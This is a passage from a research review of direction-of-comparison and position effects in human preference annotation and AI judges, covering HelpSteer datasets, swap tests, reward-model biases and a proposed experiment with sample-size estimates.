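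With this prediction, researchers can explain away a failure to find the effect by saying the participants were too careless, as well as by saying they were too careful. Even so, motivation does little to explain Schnell's failed replications. People may think carefully about their own relationships, but they would have done so in the original study too. Attributing the failures to motivation would require evidence that Schnell's respondents were more motivated, or much less motivated, than the original ones.

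### Reasons and overall impressions

In two studies, Hodges asked some participants to list reasons for their feelings about student government candidates or college courses before rating them. Listing reasons reduced the outsized influence of the second option's unique features.

Hodges analysed the content of the reasons and suggests two explanations. Participants may have considered the unique features of both options instead of concentrating on those of the second, which would resemble the effect of accuracy motivation. Or they may have evaluated the options more globally, which would suggest that the direction effect weakens when people stop comparing feature by feature.

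*The Role of Direction of Comparison, Attribute-Based Processing, and Attitude-Based Processing* (Mantel and Kardes, 1999) studied this second possibility in consumers' choices between brands. It distinguished comparing specific attributes, such as two phones' battery life and weight, from comparing overall opinions of the brands. Mantel and Kardes expected attribute comparisons to be more common among people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking.

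The direction effect appeared only in people with a high need for cognition and low involvement in the task. People with a low need for cognition tended to rely on their overall opinions. People with high involvement examined the attributes more thoroughly. Analyses of which attributes people remembered and how analytically they judged supported this explanation.

Enjoying thinking and caring about the result are different kinds of motivation, so this does not necessarily conflict with the Mannheim experiment, in which people who enjoy thinking showed a larger effect. A person can compare attributes out of habit and still stop after checking one brand's list against the other's. The effect would then occur when people make enough effort to compare attributes but not enough to check them in both directions.

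The result also favours feature matching over sensation weighting. The sensation-weighting model needs only an overall valence for each item, so it gives no particular reason to expect the effect to shrink when people compare overall opinions. The result might help explain why Englund and Hellström's effect was so small. Most people already have an opinion about dogs, cats and headaches and don't need to list their features. Wänke's pens and clothing stores were unfamiliar, so people had to rely on the features in the descriptions. But the studies differed in many other ways, and nobody seems to have directly compared the size of the effect for familiar and unfamiliar items.

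### Similarities to paid annotation

The pen experiment is the closest of these studies to annotation work, because annotators often make many comparisons in a row. They also usually judge texts that are new to them, as Wänke's participants judged unfamiliar products. Wänke reports that direction effects also occur when the features of both items stay in view during the comparison, so keeping both answers on the screen may not prevent the effect, even though the rater doesn't have to remember anything.

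Experiments with pens are still weak evidence about how annotators compare chatbot answers. A 20-minute questionnaire contains a variety of questions, while an annotator may repeat one task for hours. Repetition could cause more fatigue than Wänke's participants felt, or it could teach annotators to check both answers routinely. Quality checks could make annotators more careful, as the supposed test of social skill did for the students in Mannheim, but payment per item could make them less careful by rewarding speed.

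The direction effect may also depend on the content of the answers. An annotator checking code or arithmetic may find a single decisive error and not need to weigh many unique features. Essays or advice leave more features to weigh, which makes them more like the pens. But an annotator could instead form a quick overall impression of each essay, and Mantel and Kardes's results suggest that the effect would then be smaller.

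A developer could easily copy Hodges's method by asking annotators to list their reasons before giving a rating, as Hodges's participants did. If an annotation form asks for the rating first, annotators may simply defend a preference that the question's wording has already influenced. Hodges varied whether the options' unique features were positive or negative, not the wording of the question, so it is uncertain whether listing reasons would reduce an effect that comes from the wording.

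## Human preference datasets: what their records show and what a test would need

In some published preference datasets, annotators chose the answer in one position slightly more often than the answer in the other. The records can't show whether the wording of the comparison contributed to this. No published experiment seems to have swapped the subject and referent of the comparison in reward-model annotation while keeping the answers in the same positions. Such an experiment would need a few thousand labels, far fewer than developers collect for a single large dataset.

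### How datasets word the comparison

Recent human datasets often avoid the one-way scale of the egg example. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the annotator picks one of the six statements, and the winner is always the subject of that statement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same six statements for a dataset more than four times as large, which covers general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English.

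Two datasets from 2026 use response options that name no referent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied chatbots that remember facts about their users. Participants compared two answers to their own questions on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed people two versions of a chatbot answer that differed in where an advertisement appeared, and asked six questions about each pair, such as which version reads more smoothly.

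| Dataset | Answers on offer | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference | "Response 1 is better than Response 2", the reverse, and stronger and weaker versions of both | Directed both ways, with the winner as the subject |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | "A slightly better", "B slightly better", stronger versions of both, and "About the same" | Undirected, although each answer names the winner |
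| Ai and colleagues | "Version A", "Version B" and "Tie" | Undirected |

The instructions around a question can also frame the comparison in one direction. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues described each strength of preference with Response 1 as the subject and added "or vice-versa". They published three examples in which one response is better, and Response 1 is the better one in all three. The guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference name both responses as possible subjects.

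Annotators also had to explain their choices. The HelpSteer2 guidelines gave little guidance on wording, but about 85% of the explanations opened with a statement that one response was better, with the preferred response as its subject. The HelpSteer3 guidelines required this opening. Because annotators write the statement to justify a choice, its subject results from their judgment and is little evidence of how they made the comparison.

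Direction may matter less in these two datasets because annotators first rate each response separately on five qualities, including helpfulness. The HelpSteer3 guidelines also tell them to base the strength of their preference mainly on the difference in helpfulness. Annotators who do this have largely decided before they reach a directed statement. The wording can influence the result more on a one-way scale with no separate ratings, like the one in *Back to Blackwell*'s judge prompt.

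### The imbalance in HelpSteer2-Preference

Wang and colleagues found that annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. The remaining 22% had an average preference that rounded to zero. Most of the gap comes from slight preferences:

| Strength of preference | Response 1 | Response 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 14.8% | 18.5% | 3.7 points |
| Better or much better | 21.7% | 23.1% | 1.4 points |
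| All preferences | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 points |

Response 2 therefore won about 53.3% of the roughly 7,100 tasks that had a winner. That share is more than five standard errors from an even split, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues offer two other explanations. Stronger models may have written Response 2 more often than Response 1, in which case the labels correctly reflect a difference in quality. Or annotators may have a recency bias, meaning that the response they read later makes a stronger impression.

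The separate helpfulness ratings show a similar gap, with Response 2 rated higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. Annotators gave these ratings before they chose a comparative statement, so the wording of the statements is unlikely to be the main cause of the imbalance. But the ratings don't distinguish between the other two explanations. Response 2 could be rated higher because it came from a stronger model, or because annotators had a recency bias toward the response they read last.

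If the records identified the model behind every response, an analyst could test the first explanation by comparing the same two models in both positions. Researchers could test the second explanation by showing annotators the same pairs in reverse order.

Neither check would reveal a direction effect. The subject of the chosen statement is always the winner, so a column recording the subject would duplicate the label. To measure a direction effect, researchers have to assign the subject before the annotator decides.

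If recency caused the whole imbalance, the position effect would be about 0.13 in log-odds. With random positions, this would shrink small score gaps by less than 1%. The effect would do more harm if one model's answers usually came second.

### Comparable figures from 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues report the mean preference in HelpSteer3-Preference on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better). The last column below gives each mean divided by its standard error, calculated from the published standard deviations.

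| Part of the dataset | Tasks | Mean preference | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | +0.030 | 2.0 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 4,918 | +0.023 | 0.8 |
| Code | 8,857 | −0.128 | 6.3 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | +0.042 | 2.2 |
| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | −0.003 | 0.3 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, for comparison | 9,125 | +0.065 | 3.6 |

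The overall mean is almost zero only because a preference for Response 1 in code offsets small preferences for Response 2 elsewhere. The imbalance in code is about twice as large as that in HelpSteer2-Preference and in the opposite direction. The paper describes all these imbalances as low and gives the same two explanations as before.

The code tasks favour Response 1, which a recency bias common to all annotators can't explain. Uneven sampling could explain it if stronger coding models happened to appear first more often, so the code result makes uneven sampling somewhat more plausible. However, the annotators for code were a separate group with software engineering experience, and they may have read the responses differently.

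Ai and colleagues randomized which version appeared on the left, which makes their study a cleaner test of position. People chose the left version in 50.8% of non-tied judgments when the advertisement carried a "sponsored" label and 50.9% when it did not. Each condition had 1,548 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points if we count each comparison once. A position effect as large as the imbalance in HelpSteer2-Preference would probably have been visible.

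This suggests that people can compare answers side by side with little or no position effect when the question is undirected. But the two versions were nearly identical, so annotators could go straight to the advertisement. Two completely different answers take longer to read, so reading order could have a larger effect.

Some other published figures are less useful than they look. *PerSo* (2026), a persuasion benchmark, reports how often people chose the first or second of two persuaders. It also warns that the correct answer came second in most of the examples people saw, so the shares partly reflect which answer was correct.

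Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, combined 27,734 pairs from three human datasets and randomly chose which response in each pair to call A. This suited their study of AI judges but discarded the original positions, so the human labels in the combined data would split about evenly between A and B even if the original annotators had always chosen the response on the left.

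### Whether annotators have stable preferences

The recent paper *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested whether annotators would give the same label again. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for preferences they had originally called "much better" and 59% for "slightly better", but the sample is small and this difference could be due to chance.

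If about a third of choices change when the question stays the same, a researcher who asks the same person about a pair in both directions would see many changes even if the wording had no effect. The study would need a control group that answers the original question twice.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for larger inconsistencies in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers found pairs of identical or similar items that the same annotator had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

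Some annotators gave very different scores to the same item, or to reworded versions of it. One PRISM annotator saw the same chatbot greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

The 36% figure probably overstates the problem. PluriHarms had only seven suitable pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of them differed in harmfulness. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, 17% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. This resembles a direction effect because the wording changed while the meaning stayed roughly the same. But people rated one prompt at a time, so there was no subject or referent to swap.

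Ghafouri and colleagues also tested how much inconsistent annotators affect the combined labels. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The labels therefore depend heavily on which annotators a developer keeps, but this doesn't prove that the consistent annotators are right. An annotator who rates almost everything near 100 can't vary much, which could explain part of the link between consistency and high ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They note that more widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items and alternative wordings that such checks require.

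Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing work could be a different source of instability, gradually changing which answers annotators prefer. They plan a test of this hypothesis but do not measure such a change in annotators. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that there is less about preference ranking.

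Their model lets an answer's score depend on the rater's state, s. The reward model then learns from an average over all the states in which people produced labels:

P(A beats B) = average over s of σ(r_A,s − r_B,s)

If the effects of a rater's state vary randomly around a stable preference, they act like extra noise, but if a common state pushes judgments in a consistent direction, collecting more labels will not remove its influence. The same formula can describe a direction effect if s stands for the wording of the question. A developer can choose and record the wording, whereas public datasets seldom record a rater's workload, breaks or earlier tasks.

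The experiment with pens suggests that tired people may show a larger direction effect, so a test of direction should also record how long each annotator has been working.

### The missing experiment

A suitable experiment would cross direction with position and add an undirected question, which gives six conditions:

| | A appears first | B appears first |
|---|---|---|
| **A is the subject** | "Is A better or worse than B?" | "Is A better or worse than B?" |
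| **B is the subject** | "Is B better or worse than A?" | "Is B better or worse than A?" |
| **Undirected** | "Which answer is better?" | "Which answer is better?" |

The directed questions offer "better" and "worse" as answers because a habit of saying yes could look like an advantage for the subject in a yes-or-no question. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred pairs of answers that are close in quality. Include pairs of poor answers, because ordinary data may contain few of them. In HelpSteer2, for example, responses scored an average of 3.64 out of 4 for coherence.
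2. Ask a separate group of people to rate each answer alone. The average of the two ratings gives the pair's valence.
3. Give the answers neutral names such as "blue" and "green", and assign the names at random. Names such as "Response 1" would imply an order.
4. Each time an annotator receives a pair, assign one of the six conditions at random. Show each pair to an annotator only once, so that the reversal isn't obvious.
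5. Randomize the order of the answer options, and use "Compared with B, is A better or worse?" for half of the directed questions to separate the subject's role from word order.

The analysis can add valence to the earlier regression on direction and position:

log-odds that A is preferred = q + x(δ₀ + δ₁v) + λz

As before, x records which answer is the subject, z records which one appears first, and λ is the position effect. For an undirected question, x is 0. The other terms are:

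- **q** is the difference in quality between A and B, which the model estimates for each pair.
- **v** is the pair's valence, measured from the average of all pairs.
- **δ₀** is the direction effect for a pair of average valence, and **δ₁** is how much the effect changes with valence.

The valence prediction is that δ₁ should be positive. Without the δ₁ term, the analysis could miss an effect that changes sign between good and bad pairs.

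Besides providing a baseline, the undirected question helps estimate how much the subject's advantage depends on whether it appears first. Suppose this advantage is δ + κ when the subject appears first and δ − κ when it appears second. Across the four directed conditions, the total contribution to the log-odds for A is then δx + κz. The κ term has the same form as a position effect, so the directed conditions alone can't distinguish the two. In the undirected condition, only the ordinary position effect λ remains. If the position effect is larger in the directed conditions, the difference is an estimate of κ.

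The experiment can also allow ties. Ai and colleagues use a version of the Bradley-Terry model with an extra parameter for how readily people declare a tie. This parameter doesn't change the odds of choosing A over B among people who choose one, so the direction and position terms mean the same thing as they do without ties.

### Sample size

To compare the two directions, a researcher needs enough labels to distinguish A's share of the votes when A is the subject, p₁, from its share when A is the referent, p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of independent labels in each direction is approximately

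n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², calculated with the unrounded values of 1.96, which comes from the significance level, and 0.84, which comes from the 80% chance of detection. For shares of 50% and 55%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560.

| A's share in the two directions | δ | Comparable result | Labels in each direction |
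|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 0.10 | None | 1,560 |
| 46.7% and 53.3% | 0.13 | Imbalance in HelpSteer2-Preference | 920 |
| 46% and 54% | 0.16 | Englund and Hellström's worded comparisons | 610 |
| 45% and 24% | 0.48 | Traffic and industry survey | 77 |

A pilot study with about 150 labels would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the traffic survey. Detecting the smallest effect in the table would take 3,120 labels split evenly between the two directions, or 4,680 with an undirected group the same size as each of those. HelpSteer3-Preference has three to five annotations for each of its 40,476 tasks, or more than 120,000 in total.

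Crossing direction with position doesn't increase these totals, because every directed label contributes to both comparisons. Testing whether the direction effect depends on valence can require more labels. If half the pairs are good and half are bad, 1,560 labels in each direction are enough to detect a change in the effect from +5 percentage points in good pairs to −5 in bad ones. Detecting a drop from 5 points to zero would require about four times as many labels.

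Careless answers also increase the number of labels a test needs. If annotators answer one comparison in five at random, a 5-point difference shrinks to 4 points, and the test needs about 2,450 labels in each direction instead of 1,560.

The formula assumes independent labels, but annotators usually label many pairs. If each annotator sees only one direction, a standard correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per annotator and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same person. With 50 labels per annotator and a correlation of only 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98, which raises the required sample size from 1,560 to about 3,090. Randomizing direction for every pair an annotator sees reduces this problem, because a habit such as preferring long answers then affects both directions equally. Differences in how strongly annotators respond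 to direction still add uncertainty.

Reusing the same pairs creates a similar problem. If a researcher collects 3,120 labels on only ten pairs, the result could be precise for those pairs but a poor guide to others. Spreading the same number of labels over several hundred pairs would give a better estimate of the average effect across a dataset.

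## AI judges when the two answers are swapped

An AI judge can compare the same two answers twice without remembering its first verdict, so position effects are much easier to test in AI judges than in people. Position decided between 18% and 56% of the verdicts of three early judges. Five chat models from 2026 changed at most 6% of their verdicts because of a swap, but smaller and more specialized judges can still change many more.

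### The swap test

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Juding the Judges*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Show the judge a question and two answers, labelled Response 1 and Response 2, and ask it to choose the better one.
2. Swap the two answers, so that the old Response 1 becomes Response 2, and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.
3. Ask the same judge again.
4. Compare the two choices. A consistent judge picks the same answer both times. If it picks the same label both times, position has decided the verdict.

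In their illustration, the question asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100. One answer is just "5050" and the other also shows the formula. The judge first prefers the answer with the formula because it gives more detail. After the swap, the judge prefers the bare number because it is more concise. Each explanation sounds reasonable, so reading only one of them would not reveal the problem.

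Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders, and each pair has one better answer.

| Judge's choices in the two orders | Pairs | When the better answer is first | When the better answer is second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better answer both times | 60 | Right | Right |
| The worse answer both times | 15 | Wrong | Wrong |
| The first answer both times | 18 | Right | Wrong |
| The second answer both times | 7 | Wrong | Right |

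Researchers summarize such results in three main ways:

- **Swap consistency** is 60 + 15 = 75%. It includes the 15 pairs on which the judge is consistently wrong.
- **The share of pairs decided by position** is 18 + 7 = 25%.
- **The accuracy difference between orders** is 78% − 67% = 11 percentage points, which is also 18 − 7.

The last two measures can differ widely, because one adds the pairs where the judge picks the first answer both times to the pairs where it picks the second both times, while the other subtracts one group from the other. If a judge does each on 20 out of 100 pairs, its accuracy difference is zero, although position decides 40% of its verdicts.

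Shi and colleagues also propose a "preference fairness" score, which runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first answer to 1 for one that always picks the second. Before rescaling, their formula simplifies to the share of second-position pairs minus the share of first-position pairs. In the example, the unscaled score is −11 points, which is the accuracy difference with its sign reversed.

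Some verdicts would change even without a swap. A judge that chose at random would put about 25 pairs in each row of the table and have a swap consistency of 50%. Shi and colleagues therefore also send the same prompt several times to see how often the judge gives the same verdict.

### Early results

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model on pairs of summaries. The largest model chose the summary in the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%.

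The smallest model chose the second summary in 99% of the verdicts that were decided by position, which random choice can't explain. The largest model chose the first summary in 94% of such verdicts. These figures imply that accuracy differs between the two orders by about 16 percentage points for the largest model and 55 for the smallest.

The summaries were also easier to compare than usual, because Lee and colleagues kept only pairs for which a human annotator was highly confident about which was better. Position would probably have decided more verdicts in an unfiltered sample.

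In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed experiments from January 2025 in which older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, chose between a human-written and an AI-written description of the same product, research paper or film. In the 27 runs with records of position, position decided the choice for between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. The models chose the first description between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the run.

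Position effects this large can hide a real preference. Each pair decided by position gives one vote to each description, which pulls the overall result towards 50%. When Llama 3.1 70B compared its own product descriptions with human ones, it chose its own 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time among items where the swap didn't change its choice. The overall figure made it seem to favour its own descriptions about 20 points less than those of other models, but excluding the items decided by position almost eliminated this gap.

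The effect can also be unstable. When GPT-3.5 made the same film comparisons twice on the same day, it chose the first description 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other.

### Specialized judges

Developers also train models specifically to compare answers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested five of these models on six benchmarks with the answers in their original order, with every pair reversed, and with a random mixture of the two orders. The table gives accuracy in the two fixed orders on two instruction-following benchmarks. The last column gives the largest accuracy difference among the three arrangements on each benchmark, averaged over all six.

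| Judge | PPE-IFEval | InfoBench | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6% and 75.8% | 62.3% and 74.2% | 22.1 points |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek version) | 52.8% and 54.7% | 78.3% and 68.4% | 6.2 points |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen version) | 54.8% and 50.4% | 81.8% and 69.9% | 4.6 points |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8% and 67.2% | 80.9% and 78.5% | 2.5 points |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8% and 71.0% | 86.1% and 87.9% | 1.3 points |

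RRM-7B's result on PPE-IFEval implies that swapping the answers changed whether the model was right on at least 46% of pairs, and that it was right in both orders on at most 29.6%. With the two orders mixed at random, its accuracy was 51.0%, which looks like guessing and hides the strong position effect.

Rubric-ARM is the team's own model, and they credit its stability to shuffling the answers during training. It may also be stable because it compares the answers using a list of criteria written beforehand for the prompt. Rubric-RM also uses such a list and was nearly as stable, so the criteria may account for much of the improvement. The table doesn't show how often either model changed its verdict, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the accuracy figures.

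Video judges have the same problem. *AesRM* (Han, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three reward models reversed their preference when the two videos were swapped. On a benchmark of visual quality labelled by experts, an existing model, UniRM, reversed on 30% of pairs, and the paper's two new models reversed on 16% and 21%. On GenAI-Bench, which records more general human preferences, all three reversed on 10% to 11%. A judge's position effect on one kind of comparison may therefore not be a good predictor of its position effect on another.

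### General-purpose models in 2026

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested judges in October 2026 on 439 questions from public preference datasets. Each judge saw every pair twice in the same order and once with the answers swapped. They call the share of verdicts that changed after the swap, minus the share that changed on repetition, the excess.

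The excess was at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five chat models from 2026: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. For the two older judges, it was 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. The five do not include the most capable models of late 2026, but position effects have become much smaller in ordinary chat models.

Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts when given an identical prompt again, while GPT-6.1 Sol changed only about 2%. Counting every verdict that changed after a swap would therefore make Haiku look more sensitive to position than it is. Subtracting the rate of change on identical prompts corrects for this, but it can subtract slightly too much, because a random change sometimes cancels a change caused by the swap.

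The same study included eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They cost far less than chat models, so developers may want to label large datasets with them. All eight showed a position effect, with an excess of up to 24 in 100, even though every judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore the order of the answers. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are adaptations of Qwen3.8-27B, which showed almost no position effect as a chat model. Lukassen and colleagues can't say whether the cause is the extra training, the form of the request, the lack of a written explanation or the way the model gives its verdict.

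Other results show that recently released models can still favour one position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of summaries from the SummEval dataset in both orders. It chose the same position both times on 795 pairs, and on 794 of those it chose the second. GPT-4o-mini chose the second position on 273 of its 300 such pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 68 of 106. Claude Haiku 5.5 did much better in the October test, but the tasks and prompts differed, so the newer model may not account for all of the improvement.

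*Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges on the MT-Bench benchmark by how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The distance ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Reasoning models and the most advanced models generally did best, and small, cheap ones did worst.

This measure is half the difference in accuracy between the two answer orders. If there were no ties, Qwen 3 8B must therefore have changed its choice on at least 38% of pairs. By this measure, Gemini favoured neither position overall, but it could still have changed many verdicts in both directions.

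### Why judges favour different positions

None of these studies identifies why one judge favours the first answer and another the second. Several influences could be involved:

- The judge reads the second answer last, just before it gives a verdict, which might make that answer more influential.
- The first answer might set the standard for judging the second.
- A model may be more likely to produce one label, such as "A" or "1", whatever the label refers to.
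- A judge trained on pairs in which the better answer usually came second could learn to expect it there.

The measured position effect is the sum of such influences, so a modest change in one could reverse it. This would help explain how models from the same family, such as the large and small versions of PaLM 2, can favour opposite positions. An experimenter could separate the effect of the label from that of the position by labelling the first answer "B" and the second "A" in half of the comparisons.

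The direction and size of the effect vary so much that a developer can't measure it in one judge and apply the same correction to another. A new version of the same judge, or a new task, also needs its own test.

### Why close pairs suffer most

A position effect changes a verdict only if it is larger than the difference in quality. Suppose a judge gives the first answer a bonus of 0.5, and the short egg answer is better than the long one by 0.2. The short answer wins by 0.7 when it comes first and loses by 0.3 when it comes second. If it were better by 2, it would win by 2.5 when first and by 1.5 when second, so swapping the answers would not change the verdict.

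Shi and colleagues found this pattern in more than 100,000 judgments by 12 AI judges. The judges became more consistent as the quality gap between the answers grew, while the length of the question and answers made little difference.

The typed decision models provide more direct evidence, because their probabilities show how close each verdict was. Lukassen and colleagues pooled the results of most of their bias tests, including the position test. They found that 30% of verdicts changed when the model had originally given its preferred answer a probability below 60%, compared with only 3% when that probability was above 90%.

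In the position test and three others, a typical model's probability moved by more than 10 percentage points on about a fifth of prompts without changing the verdict. A count of changed verdicts would not include these shifts, but a developer who uses the probability as a reward would pass them on to the policy.

Close pairs are common in reward-model training because developers often compare two answers from the same model. A benchmark of pairs with an obvious winner could therefore underestimate the position effect in real training labels. One wrong label on a near-tie does little harm because the answers are almost equally good, but many such labels do harm when they favour the same source or style.

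### The order of options inside a single text

Swapping two candidate answers can't change a scalar reward model's scores, but the order of options in the user's prompt can. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found this effect in all five scalar reward models they tested.

In one experiment, the prompt ended with a sentence of the form "The answer is either W, X, Y, or Z." The reward model scored each option as a reply, and the researchers counted the model as correct if the right option got the highest score. They then moved the right option to a different place in the list, changed nothing else, and scored the same replies again.

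The accuracy of Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the strongest reward models available, differed by 24 points on school mathematics questions depending on whether the right option came first or last. It showed no difference on BigBench, a varied set of reasoning tasks. An older model based on DeBERTa had a gap of 37 points on the mathematics questions. It favoured the last option, while the other four models generally favoured the first.

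The base model also seems to affect the size of the gap. Skywork-Qwen-8B had the same reward training as Skywork-Llama-8B but started from a different language model, and its gap on the mathematics questions was only 7.5 points.

Suppose a user asks whether to boil an egg for four, six, eight or ten minutes. A reward model with this weakness might score "six minutes" higher if the user had listed it first. A policy trained on those scores could learn to favour whichever option users mention first. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy to test this.

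This effect doesn't violate the symmetry condition of the Bradley-Terry model, because each reply to a given prompt still has a single score. It is only weak evidence of position or direction effects in the training labels, because the tendency could come from the base language model.

### Position and direction change together

The judge in Shi and colleagues' illustration is asked to choose the better response, and the judges in the October 2026 test had to pick A or B. Neither format makes one answer the subject of the comparison, so these results mainly measure the effect of position, together with any preference for a label. They provide little evidence about how the same judges would respond to a directed question.

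If the prompt always makes the first answer the subject of the comparison, as in *Back to Blackwell*, swapping the answers changes both their positions and the direction of comparison. A judge could then pass the swap test because the two effects happen to cancel out.

Suppose an answer gains 0.6 in log-odds from coming second and another 0.6 from being the grammatical subject of the question. When the question is "Is the first answer better than the second?", the first answer gains from being the subject and the second gains from its position, so the two effects cancel. Swapping the answers makes no difference, and the judge appears unbiased. If the developer later changes the question to "Is the second answer better than the first?", the second answer gets both advantages and would win 77% of comparisons between equally good answers. To detect the two effects separately, the developer has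 to reword the question without moving the answers.

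## AI judges when the question is reworded

Rewording a question can change an AI model's verdict on the same material, but researchers have not yet shown that the choice of subject in a comparison has an effect of its own. The experiments that swap subject and referent cannot distinguish a direction effect from an effect of word order or a tendency to answer "yes". No published experiment with AI judges or human annotators seems to have swapped the subject and referent roles of two chatbot answers while keeping both answers in the same positions.

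### Reversing a similarity question

Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, repeated Tversky and Gati's country experiment on eight models, including Mistral 7B, several Llama models and GPT-4. Each model rated the 21 pairs of countries from 0 to 20 in both directions. The researchers tried three wordings:

- "assess the degree to which A is similar to B", which is closest to the original
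- "is A similar to B?"
- "how similar are A and B?", which is undirected

They also used four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, for a total of 96 combinations. A combination counted as humanlike if its ratings were significantly higher when the lesser-known country came first and did not differ significantly when a single prompt asked for both directions. The paper reports nine humanlike combinations in its text but lists eight in its table.

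With 96 tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, chance alone would produce about five significant results in the predicted direction. The successes also look erratic. GPT-4 passed with the original wording at a temperature of 0.5, but not at the other three temperatures. Three of the eight listed combinations used the undirected wording, where Tversky expected no asymmetry. If those three results are real, the order of the countries in the prompt is a more likely cause than the direction of comparison.

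When one prompt asked for ratings in both directions, GPT-4 and the two Llama 3 models always gave two identical ratings. They may simply have repeated their first number. Aguilar and Medin's participants, by contrast, showed an asymmetry only when they rated both directions.

This is the most direct replication of a human experiment on direction of comparison, but it is weak evidence about reward-model labels. It tested similarity judgments rather than preferences, the models are old, and swapping the countries changed both which one was the subject and which was mentioned first.

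### Reversing a factual comparison

Later work reverses real comparisons, though these are about facts. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X located south of Y?" and "Is Y located south of X?" The correct answer is yes for exactly one question in each pair. They asked 15 chat and reasoning models, and one base model with no chatbot training, each question ten times.

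GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 13.5% of question pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget on 0.04%. These figures count only severe contradictions, where accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions and the errors matched the model's general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. A direction effect that moved answers by 10 points would not be counted.

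In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly denied that the river is south of the salt flat in 198 of 200 responses. In 126 of 200 responses, it also denied that the salt flat is south of the river, often on the grounds that "south of" has no meaning between continents, although a map shows that it is south of the river. If the question had been which of two essays is better, the same pattern would have looked like a disadvantage for the essay named as the subject.

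Arcuschin and colleagues attribute most such contradictions to a lean towards yes or no that depends on the question template, such as "released later than" for films. They could predict about two-thirds of the variation in this lean between templates from Llama 3.3 70B's internal activations before it began to reason. They acknowledge that rewording a question might instead change the facts a model recalls.

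Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, came closer to changing only the question. They gave models a short story and asked whether one event happened later than another. Keeping the story the same, they then swapped the two events in the question and, in a separate test, replaced "later" with "earlier". DeepSeek-V2 Chat gave compatible answers in 92% of cases after the swap and 91% after the word change. The figures were 67% and 82% for GPT-3.5, and 56% and 50% for Llama 2 7B, where random answers would score 50%. A model that often answers yes would contradict itself in both tests, so the results don't isolate the effect of which event is the grammatical subject.

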